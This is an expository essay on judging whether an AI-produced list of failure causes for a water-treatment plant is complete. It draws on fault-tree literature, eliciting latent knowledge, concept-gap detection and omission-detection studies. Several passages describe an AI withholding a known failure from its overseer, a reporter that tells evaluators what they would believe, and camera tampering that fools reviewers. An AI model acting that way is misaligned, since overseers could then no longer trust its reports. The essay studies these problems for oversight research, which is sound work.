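# Checking whether an AI's list of possible failures is complete when some failures lie beyond human concepts

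## What would make a list of failure causes complete?

A failure decomposition breaks down one unwanted outcome into the causes or scenarios that could produce it. Engineers make them for nuclear reactors, spacecraft and other systems in which accidents are rare and severe. They do this because nobody can look at a whole power station and judge how likely it is to fail, but people can judge how often a particular pump stops. A capable AI system can also produce a decomposition, including one of the ways a plant under its own control might fail. An overseer, which may be a person or an institution, then has to decide whether to rely on the decomposition.

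Suppose the overseer checks every branch of the decomposition (a cause, or a group of causes) and finds that the descriptions are accurate and the probabilities agree with the maintenance records. The decomposition could still be missing a branch, and checking the branches one at a time would not reveal it, because the overseer can only check branches that are listed. Whether the list is complete also depends on what "complete" means. Risk analysts have used the word for several different things, and a list can be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another.

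### Fault trees and scenario lists

One standard form of decomposition is the fault tree, a diagram that shows how combinations of causes produce an unwanted outcome. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training text for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how to build one. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome, called the top event, at the top of the page, lists what could immediately cause it, and then does the same for each cause. Gates connect each event to the causes below it. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, while an AND gate means that all of them must occur. In the handbook's example of an AND gate, a site loses all its own direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.

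The analyst extracts the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that together are enough to produce the top event, but not if any one is removed. The failures of the two generators and the battery form a minimal cut set with three members. A cut set with one member is a component failure that produces the top event by itself.

If the failures are independent, the analyst then multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results. The sum slightly overestimates the probability of failure because two cut sets can occur together, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

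The other common form is a plain list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built a definition of risk on such lists. They start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the list answers all three for one scenario, which gives a triplet of scenario *s*, probability *p* and consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set:

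R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In this first version, the set holds the scenarios that the analysts can think of. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a small "c", for "complete", after the closing bracket, and so defined risk as the complete set of triplets. He explained that analysts want to know all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". The second standard is much weaker, and applying it requires some measure of importance.

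Vesely and colleagues similarly warn that the faults in a fault tree "are not exhaustive" and cover only those the analyst finds most credible.

### A missing branch at a water plant

Suppose an AI controller runs a water-treatment plant. The top event is "untreated water reaches the mains". The overseer asks the AI to break this event down into its causes, and the AI names four branches under a single OR gate.

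| Branch | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Both disinfectant pumps fail | 0.0004 |
| Staff leave a bypass valve open after maintenance | 0.0003 |
| A faulty sensor reports raw water as treated | 0.0002 |
| A power cut stops treatment while water keeps flowing | 0.0001 |
| Total | about 0.0010 |

The pump branch contains an AND gate. If each of the two pumps has a 0.02 probability of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Each of the other branches is a single cause. Together, the branches give a total of about one chance in a thousand per year.

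Suppose there is a fifth way for untreated water to reach the mains, with a yearly probability of 0.0020, and the AI's list does not contain it. The true total is 0.0030, three times the calculated one. The overseer can test the pumps, read the maintenance log, recalibrate the sensor and telephone the electricity company, and will find all four figures correct. The error is in the unwritten assumption that the OR gate has no other inputs. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) likewise note that analysts who add up a model of this kind implicitly assume it is complete, although it contains only the causes they know about.

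The overseer cannot treat the calculated total as a minimum. Although a missing input to an OR gate can only make the total too low, a missing input to an AND gate can make it too high. If the plant had a third disinfectant pump that the analyst overlooked, the probability of the pump branch would be lower than 0.0004. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gave reasons to suspect errors in both directions in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of accident risks at American nuclear power plants. Doubts about completeness suggested that the study's figures were too low, while its failure to give operators credit for improvising during an accident suggested that they were too high. The reviewers could not say which effect was larger.

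A threefold error is plausible. The handbook works through a tree for a pressure tank that bursts if its pump runs for too long. One relay, which can stick closed, accounts for 86% of the probability of a burst. Vesely and colleagues report that the most common mistake students make with this tree is to jump from the burst tank straight to the pressure switch, which leaves out the relay. By the handbook's figures, the full tree gives about 35 chances in a million of a burst. The tree without the relay gives about 5, which is too low by a factor of seven even though every remaining number is correct.

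The Space Shuttle is a real example, though a less clear-cut one. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, looks back at earlier flights using a risk model that NASA built after both Shuttle disasters. It estimates that just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times. The paper classes these risks as underappreciated rather than unknown, because engineers already knew that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. In the water plant example, this would be like listing a branch but giving it far too small a number. Checking the listed figures closely enough might have caught that error, but checking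 the four listed branches would never reveal the 0.0020.

### Four meanings of "complete"

A list is complete in the logical sense if the top event cannot happen without at least one of the branches happening. This standard is the easiest to meet, although it sounds the most demanding. Kaplan and Garrick meet it by adding a category called "other", which contains every scenario not already listed. The overseer of the water plant can do the same by adding a fifth line, "all other causes", known as a residual branch. The list then covers every case, but the last line has no probability assigned to it. Kaplan and Garrick admit that this looks like a trick, but they defend it because it turns the complaint that the list is incomplete into a question about how probable the "other" category is.

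Lewis and colleagues, on the other hand, call it "conceptually impossible" to be complete in a mathematical sense when constructing fault trees. There is no real conflict here. They were thinking of writing down every accident sequence, and a line that reads "other" writes down none of them. (Analysts can also prove that a tree covers every failure in a stated model of the plant. This is relative completeness, and it is only as good as the model.)

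A second meaning of "complete" is that the list names most of the causes. At the water plant it names four out of five, but that fraction depends on how finely the causes are divided. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario such as "pipe break" is really a category that includes breaks of many kinds and sizes. If the AI divided pump failure into twenty varieties, the list would name 23 causes out of 24, and the overseer would know no more about the cause that matters most.

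It is more useful to ask how much of the probability the named causes account for. Everett and Dezfuli define a completeness factor for this purpose, the probability due to known causes divided by the probability due to all causes:

C = P(known) / P(total)

The water plant's completeness factor is 0.0010 / 0.0030, or one third. Lewis and colleagues used a similar idea when they called a change significant if it altered the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By their test, an omission is significant if the completeness factor is one half or less, so the water plant's list fails.

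Finally, a list might be complete if it covers most of the expected harm. A branch's expected harm is its probability multiplied by its consequence, for instance the number of people who fall ill. The share of expected harm that a list covers can be larger or smaller than the share of probability it covers. The table shows five versions of the list. Each of the AI's four branches makes 100 people ill whenever it occurs, and so does the fifth cause unless the row gives another figure.

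| Version of the list | Covers every case? | Causes named | Probability named | Expected harm named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's four branches; the omitted cause has probability 0.0020 | No | 4 of 5 | 33% | 33% |
| The same, plus "all other causes" | Yes | 4 of 5 | 33% | 33% |
| Only the 0.0020 cause; the AI's four branches omitted | No | 1 of 5 | 67% | 67% |
| The AI's four branches; the omitted cause has probability 0.0001 and makes 20,000 people ill | No | 4 of 5 | 91% | 5% |
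| The AI's four branches; the omitted cause has probability 0.0020 and makes one person ill | No | 4 of 5 | 33% | 98% |

The fourth row is probably the most worrying. The named branches account for 91% of the top event's yearly probability but only 0.0010 × 100 = 0.1 expected illnesses a year, while the omitted cause accounts for 0.0001 × 20,000 = 2. An overseer who looked only at how often the top event occurs would think the list was nearly complete.

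Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as expected harm, or probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A cause with a probability of 0.0001 that makes 20,000 people ill has the same expected harm as one with a probability of 0.02 that makes 100 people ill. Most water authorities would regard the two differently. An overseer who cares about the difference needs to know whether any severe branch is missing, and a single percentage will not show that.

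Which meaning of "complete" matters depends on the decision. If the plant's licence requires the top event to happen less than once in 500 years, a yearly limit of 0.0020, the share of probability matters, because the calculated 0.0010 is within the limit but the true 0.0030 is above it. If the question is how many hospital beds the town needs, the share of harm matters. Knowing that the list covers every case or names most of the causes isn't enough to answer either question.

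The overseer cannot calculate either of the two useful measures from the list, because both have a denominator that includes whatever is missing. Lewis and colleagues set a practical standard, which is to show with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are left out. They noted that analysts may drop a sequence as too improbable or may never think of it. The contributions of dropped sequences can still be roughly summed. The reviewers saw no reason to doubt the study team's assurance that this sum was small, though they had not verified it independently. Some of the reviewers admitted to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up" about the sequences nobody had thought of.

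Kaplan and Garrick considered a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who argued, roughly, that nobody should rely on a risk analysis with an incomplete list of failures. They replied that whatever people do instead of building reactors also needs a risk analysis, with the same inherent limitation, so the limitation cannot favour one option over another. This seems right only if the omissions are of similar size for both options. Everett and Dezfuli observe that known causes can be a small fraction of all causes, "especially for new systems". The lists for a water plant with a new AI controller and for one that human operators have run for forty years would both be incomplete, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally incomplete.

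In a conference address 37 years after his paper with Kaplan, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) said that incompleteness was still the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out above all others. He mostly blamed practice, arguing that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but don't do them because regulations don't require it and too many decision-makers are content to comply. He wanted assessments to include, among other things, land contamination, recovery after an accident, reactors on one site affecting each other, and sabotage. All of these already have names, and an analyst told to include them would know where to begin. More diligence and stricter rules would help with such omissions, but they would do much less for a failure that nobody involved can describe.

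## How can a failure lie beyond human concepts?

The missing fifth cause at the water plant has a probability of 0.0020 but no description yet. The nature of the cause doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it does affect what the overseer can do. If any engineer would recognise the cause, the AI could complete the list by describing it in one sentence. If the cause depends on a distinction that the AI uses and people lack, the AI may not be able to do this.

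This second situation is a concept gap, in which an AI system tracks a distinction that the overseer has no concept for. Many missing branches involve no concept gap, and some gaps are much easier to close than others.

### Four kinds of missing branch

| Kind of failure | Instance at the water plant | What the overseer could do with a report of it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked: people have the concept but did not think of the failure | A farmer connects a private well to the mains, and a drop in pressure draws the well water in | Understand it at once and add a branch |
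| Teachable: people lack the concept but can learn it | A certain rhythm of small valve movements, spread over hours, carries raw water past the point where the pumps add disinfectant | Learn to spot the rhythm from examples |
| Known only by its effects: people can see the result but cannot learn the concept | The AI predicts bad nights from a pattern in 5,000 sensor readings that no engineer can learn | Sample the water on those nights and confirm that it is untreated, without knowing why |
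| Unrepresentable: people can grasp neither the cause nor the result | The AI separates two states of the plant, and people can neither learn the difference nor recognise anything that follows from it | Nothing, at least directly |

The last row is hard to fill in because people can represent anything they can describe. Its entry therefore describes a failure beyond human concepts only indirectly.

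There is also reason to think that an unrepresentable failure cannot belong to this tree. Every branch leads to the top event, "untreated water reaches the mains", which people understand, so any missing cause has at least one effect that a laboratory can detect. A truly unrepresentable failure would belong to a different tree, which nobody has drawn because nobody could write down its top event.

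A failure's recognisable effects can appear too late to prevent harm. If the cause has a yearly probability of 0.0020, the first such effect takes 500 years to appear, on average, and by then the town has already drunk the water. The effects help in advance only if someone can produce them in a test or a simulation, which would show that the failure can happen but not explain why.

Overlooked failures need little proof. The students who jump from the burst tank to the pressure switch leave out the relay, even though they know what a relay is. The other three kinds all involve a concept gap, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

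### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a new concept from a machine comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program's internal representations for concepts that human players do not seem to have, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

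The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers and filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. A concept counted as teachable only if another network could learn it from example positions, a test that removed 97.6% of the concepts. They judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

The grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied further puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores were 6 to 42 percentage points higher on the final puzzles than on the first ones, though the teaching failed for one concept.

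A gain of 6 points is small, and four people are too few to separate the effect of the teaching from that of ordinary practice with much confidence. Still, grandmasters already know nearly everything that people know about chess, so teaching them something new is hard. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), stresses that the method did not require anyone to know beforehand what the new knowledge was or where to look for it, which an overseer would not know either.

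The rejected 97.6% may include some directions that were noise and some concepts that a grandmaster could learn from examples even though a network could not. It therefore shouldn't be read as the share of AlphaZero's concepts that lie beyond people. Because the study tested people only on concepts that had already proved easy to teach to a network, it cannot show how many of the rest people could learn.

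Chess is also easy to teach because AlphaZero can supply as many positions as a lesson needs, and a wrong answer does no harm. The engineers at the water plant would need examples of the dangerous valve rhythm, and these would have to come from a simulation because the failure occurs only once in 500 years. If the simulator leaves out the physics behind the rhythm, it can't produce those examples.

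Machines that learn without human examples can still develop concepts similar to ours. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged as the program trained. By analogy, a plant controller would probably have a concept close to the engineers' idea of a failed pump. This gives the overseer little reassurance, because a list can match human concepts almost everywhere and still omit an important failure.

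The evidence is weaker for failures that people can know only by their effects. The concept that the grandmasters did not learn may be an example, since anyone can see whether a chess program's moves win games without understanding why. But the grandmasters might have learned the concept from a better lesson.

There are arguments that unrepresentable failures could occur, but no confirmed example. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect an advanced AI to form concepts unlike ours. First, there may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and human needs and brains favour one of them. Second, other concepts may be more useful for hard tasks. Third, the true structure of the world may be very different from how human concepts depict it, in which case a better model would move away from those concepts.

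The essay considers alien concepts unlikely for ordinary objects such as dogs and chairs, because the best way to predict what people will call a dog may be to use the features that people use. It considers them very likely in fundamental physics and mathematics. It also expects an AI to invent concepts freely for particular purposes, as people invented the pawn for chess. A controller's way of sorting the states of a water plant seems closest to these invented concepts.

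None of this quite shows that some concepts are impossible for humans to represent. The essay's example is a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and struggles to explain how they work, but people did eventually learn the physics. The argument therefore supports the existence of concepts that are slow and hard to teach better than the existence of concepts that nobody could ever learn.

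The lack of a confirmed example is only weak evidence that no such failures exist, because confirming one would require someone to represent it. An observer could at most record a long series of failed attempts to teach people the concept, which would look the same if no one had found the right lesson yet.

### Why the AI might leave the branch out

The overseer would see the same four-branch list in three quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

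The AI may not know about the fifth cause. Questioning it would then not reveal the cause, and the overseer would need another source, such as a second AI system or a test of the plant. In a borderline case, the AI has all the facts that imply the cause but has never put them together. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (Belardinelli and Schipper, 2024) discusses knowledge that a system has but has not yet computed as one meaning of "implicit knowledge." More time to reason might help in that case.

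Alternatively, the AI may represent the cause internally but fail to convey it in the list. Its internal model distinguishes the dangerous valve rhythm from harmless ones, but it writes the list in the engineers' vocabulary, which has no word for that rhythm. The AI might then list "valve fault", and the engineers would inspect the valves, find them in good order, and mark that branch as checked.

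Finally, the AI may know the cause and be able to express it, but withhold it. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold information that an overseer would probably miss. They note that natural examples of this are limited.

If the AI knows something that is not on the list, the overseer faces the problem of training it to report what it knows when people cannot check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and describes it using an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. People choose between the AI's plans by looking at what a camera would show afterwards. Under some plans, someone tampers with the camera so that it shows a diamond when the vault is empty. The AI can predict the misleading picture correctly only if its model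 takes the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows about the tampering.

The natural remedy is to add a component, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, that answers questions by drawing on the AI's internal model. People train the reporter on scenes so simple that they are sure of the right answers. They then hope that it will stay honest in scenes they cannot follow. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

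- A direct translator works out what is happening according to the AI's own model and converts the result into human terms. If the model records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and answers with that.

In simple scenes the person's conclusion is correct, so the two reporters give identical answers and training rewards them equally. Their answers differ only when the camera would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because only the human simulator reproduces those mistakes.

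The same ambiguity affects lists of failures. Suppose engineers train the water plant's AI by marking its lists as complete or incomplete. A human simulator would learn to produce whatever list the engineers would mark as complete. Training would not teach it to include the valve rhythm, since no engineer would notice that it was missing.

A direct translator would be far better, but even a perfect one would not give people the concept they lack. It answers in categories that people already have, and the rhythm isn't one of them. It could still answer "no" to the question "Will the water be safe tonight?". Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the vault: people who were told that the camera was misleading could reject a plan without learning how the tampering worked. A direct translator would therefore warn people about some failures they have no concept for, provided that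 somebody thought to ask about the right night.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, asked whether any training method could guarantee an honest reporter. They describe the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. They call an answer truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful.

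Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent has enough capability and information to work out the right value, its honest answers and its truthful answers are the same. Feedback that rewards correct answers then also rewards honesty, as long as the evaluator can tell which answers are correct.

Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in at least one situation that the training does not include. Suppose also that the training method does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in the training situations over the others. Then, according to the theorem, the method may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. Therefore, no method that relies only on feedback about the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

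Their example is an AI that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in the training set, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. They come apart on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A companion theorem is harsher. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every fully capable agent ends up imitating the evaluator. (This result also relies on some technical conditions about the decision the agent faces.)

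The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the AI or have some other way of preferring an honest agent to an equally capable imitator. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which try to read a model's internal representations, as a source of feedback. The theorem also does not establish how often training goes wrong. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000, and with one that always fails in practice.

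The proof assumes that the developers and the AI share the same set of variables, each with its own name, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. This condition matters most for a list of failures, and it makes the problem easier than the one the overseer faces. The overseer could ask "What was the chlorine level at noon?" in this form, but not "What have we left out?" Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside differences in concepts, as well as questions about what causes what. A gap in concepts would remain even if every AI answered honestly. The theorem is about hidden values, such as the position of Neptune before anyone had seen it. Astronomers already had the concept of a planet, and they had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

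### Contradictions that reveal a missing concept

An overseer might be able to detect a missing concept without asking the AI to describe it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for places where a model's internal representations do not fit human concepts.

They explain the idea with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates with two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to fall when the other rises. But the Earth is round, and going down towards its centre brings the traveller closer to both poles at once. On a globe of radius 1, a traveller on the equator is about 1.57 from each pole, measured along the surface. At a depth of 0.5, on a smaller sphere inside the globe, both distances are about 0.79. The traveller has no concept of depth, so cannot make sense of this.

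The formal test needs three concepts, of which people know two. Let Z₁₂ measure how strongly the known concepts 1 and 2 go together, from −1 (opposed) to +1 (aligned). Let S₁₃ and S₂₃ do the same for each known concept and a third direction, which a program has found in the model's internal numbers without human labels. The three are "frustrated" if

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ × S₂₃)

For the traveller, the distances to the two poles are opposed, so Z₁₂ is negative. Depth is opposed to both distances, so S₁₃ and S₂₃ are both negative and their product is positive. Because the signs differ, the test reports a contradiction. The conflict is with what people expect from the two concepts they have, not with logic, since three quantities can be related in this way.

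How to measure "going together" turns out to matter. The simplest measure is Euclidean, which compares two directions in the model using all its internal numbers equally, including those with no bearing on the task. Parisini and colleagues instead weight the comparison by a matrix:

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

Here p is the probability a model assigns to the answer "yes", and g measures how that answer responds to small changes in the model's internal numbers. The average is over inputs where the model is unsure. Directions that do not affect the answer therefore have no weight.

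They tested both measures on a made-up task of predicting whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance of a given point. The known concepts were the distances to the two poles, and depth was hidden. They ran 50 simulations on a round Earth and 50 on a flat one. With the task-aligned measure, the frustration score was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the shape had no effect). With the Euclidean measure, the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.118).

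A missing concept can also distort the concepts people already have. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a further 600 simulated datasets, and these models had to make predictions through the known concepts. When the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones, the models predicted less accurately and learned distorted relationships between the known concepts. If the same thing happened at the water plant, a missing branch might make some listed branches misleading.

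The tests on real data were more modest. One used 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which are opposed, and the hidden one was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The other test used photographs of gulls and terns. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the hidden one was a solid wing pattern. In both tests, frustration between the two known concepts fell after the researchers added the third (p = 0.0488 each time, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Each test's scores came from ten overlapping splits of the same data, so the evidence is probably weaker than ten separate experiments would give. The researchers also knew the hidden concepts and had chosen them because they conflicted with the others. Nobody has yet shown that the method can find a concept that people lack.

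Suppose that it can. At the water plant, engineers expect the bacterial count to fall when the chlorine level rises. If the AI relies on an unnamed internal feature that rises with both, the signs of the three relationships conflict, and the engineers have reason to think their concepts leave something out. They should compare the score with scores from similar models before reading much into it, because the simulations show a difference between groups of runs, not what any single score means. But a clear and repeated contradiction would be good evidence of a missing concept, even if nobody could identify it.

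Finding no contradiction is not evidence of completeness, as the flat-Earth simulations show. Depth is hidden there too and still affects whether the treasure is within reach, but it is unrelated to the distances from the two poles, so there is no contradiction to find. A hidden concept can also agree with the known ones, and then the signs match and the test again finds nothing. If the valve rhythm is unrelated to both chlorine and bacteria when the plant runs normally, the engineers could pass the test and still be missing the 0.0020.

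In principle, poorer predictions could be another sign. If the outcome depends heavily on something hidden, a model restricted to the known concepts may predict it less well than an unrestricted one, whether or not the signs conflict. But measuring the difference requires a record of outcomes that includes failures, and a plant that fails once in 333 years has too few.

### What an agent can know about its own unawareness

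Being unaware of a possible failure is different from being uncertain about it. An engineer who wonders whether the farmer's well has contaminated the mains is uncertain, but one who has never thought of this possibility is unaware of it and has not assigned it even a low probability.

Belardinelli and Schipper connect two ways of modelling this. The first, from computer science, starts with implicit knowledge and defines explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge of something the agent is also aware of. It is built from the viewpoint of an outside modeller who can see everything the agent misses. The second, from economics, gives each agent its own, smaller set of possible states, described using only the distinctions the agent is aware of. Belardinelli and Schipper add implicit knowledge to the economists' models and the agents' own viewpoints to the computer scientists' models, then prove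 that the two extended approaches are equivalent.

On either account, an agent cannot explicitly know that it is unaware of some particular thing. To know "I am unaware of the valve rhythm", an engineer would have to be aware of everything in that sentence, including the valve rhythm, which would make the sentence false. The AI at the water plant, however, could take the position of the outside modeller and see exactly what the engineers are missing.

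This also makes unawareness hard to test. Asking an engineer "Have you considered water from private wells?" makes the engineer aware of private wells, which removes the unawareness the question was meant to detect. In a dialogue by Belardinelli and Schipper, an economist proposes offering people contracts that differ only in what happens if a certain event does or does not occur. If the difference never affects their choices, they are probably unaware of the event. This method might reveal an engineer's unawareness of private wells, but the contracts must be written by someone who already has the concept, and for the valve rhythm only the AI does.

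An agent can believe that there is something it is unaware of without naming it. "Some cause of failure has not occurred to us" does not mention the cause, so it avoids the problem with "I am unaware of the valve rhythm". Expressing this belief in logic requires a way to say "there is something such that", which the simplest models of awareness lack. The overseer can have good grounds for the belief, such as a contradiction of the kind Parisini and colleagues look for, or a history of surprises at similar plants.

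In a fault tree, the residual branch represents this belief. If the engineers later learn the concept, they can move the cause out of that branch, name it and revise the other probabilities. Until then, the general belief justifies including the branch but gives them no basis for choosing between a probability of 0.0020 and one of 0.0000002.

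## Can a reviewer notice that a branch is missing?

The overseer at the water plant could have an engineer or a second AI system check the AI's four branches for omissions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people cope with incomplete fault trees, and researchers have recently begun to test AI reviewers on similar tasks. The results are mostly discouraging, although some changes to the reviewer's task help.

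### Removing branches from a fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people's judgements change with how a fault tree is drawn. The full tree for "a car fails to start" had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some people saw this tree, and others saw a pruned version missing three of the named branches.

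*Facts vs. Fears*, a later paper by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the task. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". The students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0%.

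| Group | Branches removed | "All other problems" | What it should have been | Share of the removed probability that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches that remained. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

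The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better than the students by the measure in the last column, but only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference could be due to chance.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of the overall chance of a starting failure than people who saw the full tree. This result is perhaps more worrying for an overseer, because it suggests that a shorter list can make the whole plant seem safer.

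The "should" in these comparisons is based on what other participants said about the full tree, not on garage records, so it is a standard of consistency rather than accuracy. Naming a branch might make people exaggerate it, which would make the pruned trees look worse than they were. Either way, the answers depended heavily on which causes the tree listed.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found a similar bias in managers, which shrank when people were asked to generate more causes. That remedy makes sense if the bias comes from availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One was ambiguity, meaning that people may be unsure where a cause belongs, and so count a corroded cable under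 "battery" when the tree's author meant it to go elsewhere. The other was credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability generally caused the bias and that ambiguity made it worse in some trees.

In Ofir's experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

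At the water plant, the unlisted cause accounts for 67% of the probability of failure. If the engineers moved only 16% to 41% of that to the "all other causes" branch, as the students and mechanics did, the branch would get between 11% and 27%. These experiments only asked people to assign probability to missing causes, which is easier than identifying them.

### AI reviewers with the original in front of them

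In the simplest test, an AI reviewer gets a complete document and a copy with parts removed, and has to name what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, with about a tenth of the lines removed. It scored 14 language models by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of missing lines that the model named and the share of its named lines that were really missing. A perfect score is 100%.

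The best model averaged 71.2%. Some models scored above 90% on the number sequences, but none scored more than 40% on the code. A simple file-comparison program would get nearly everything right.

Three of the models also tried the reverse task of finding lines the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 56.9% when the models had to find omissions instead. They suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input, because a gap leaves no text to draw on. In support of this idea, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line.

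All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That finding may matter more for a list of failures, because a fault tree that lacks one branch is missing very little.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more practical case, the checking of clinical notes drafted by AI. Doctors increasingly use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a common check is to have a second language model read the transcript and the note and flag any problems. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it added or altered something.

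The study tested eight designs of AI judge and measured how often each gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean version. Guessing would give 0.50. The judges managed 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. When they saw one note at a time, as they would in a clinic, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. Rewording the instructions, voting among several judgements and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector while the judge was looking for omissions in general.

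Replacing the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller questions did help. The AI first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. Doing this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. Doing it all in one request caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. The list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the yes-or-no check on each fact for the rest.

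This is an improvement, but both versions still missed most of the omissions. Neither could detect that a note had lost its main statement of a fact if the note still mentioned that fact under another heading. Similarly, an entry for "valve fault" at the water plant could keep a reviewer from noticing that the valve rhythm is missing.

Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the car experiments, which measured how people divide up probability, while the physicians were looking for errors in a familiar kind of document. Physicians have a good idea of what a note should contain, but an engineer reviewing a list of possible failures for a new AI controller has much less knowledge to check it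 against.

To adapt the fact-by-fact method to a fault tree, a reviewer would list every component in the plant's drawings and every fault in its maintenance log, then check that each has a place in the tree. This would catch the relay that students leave out of the pressure-tank tree, because the relay is in the drawings. The valve rhythm isn't in any drawing, so it wouldn't be on the reviewer's list.

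### Reviewing a list without an answer key

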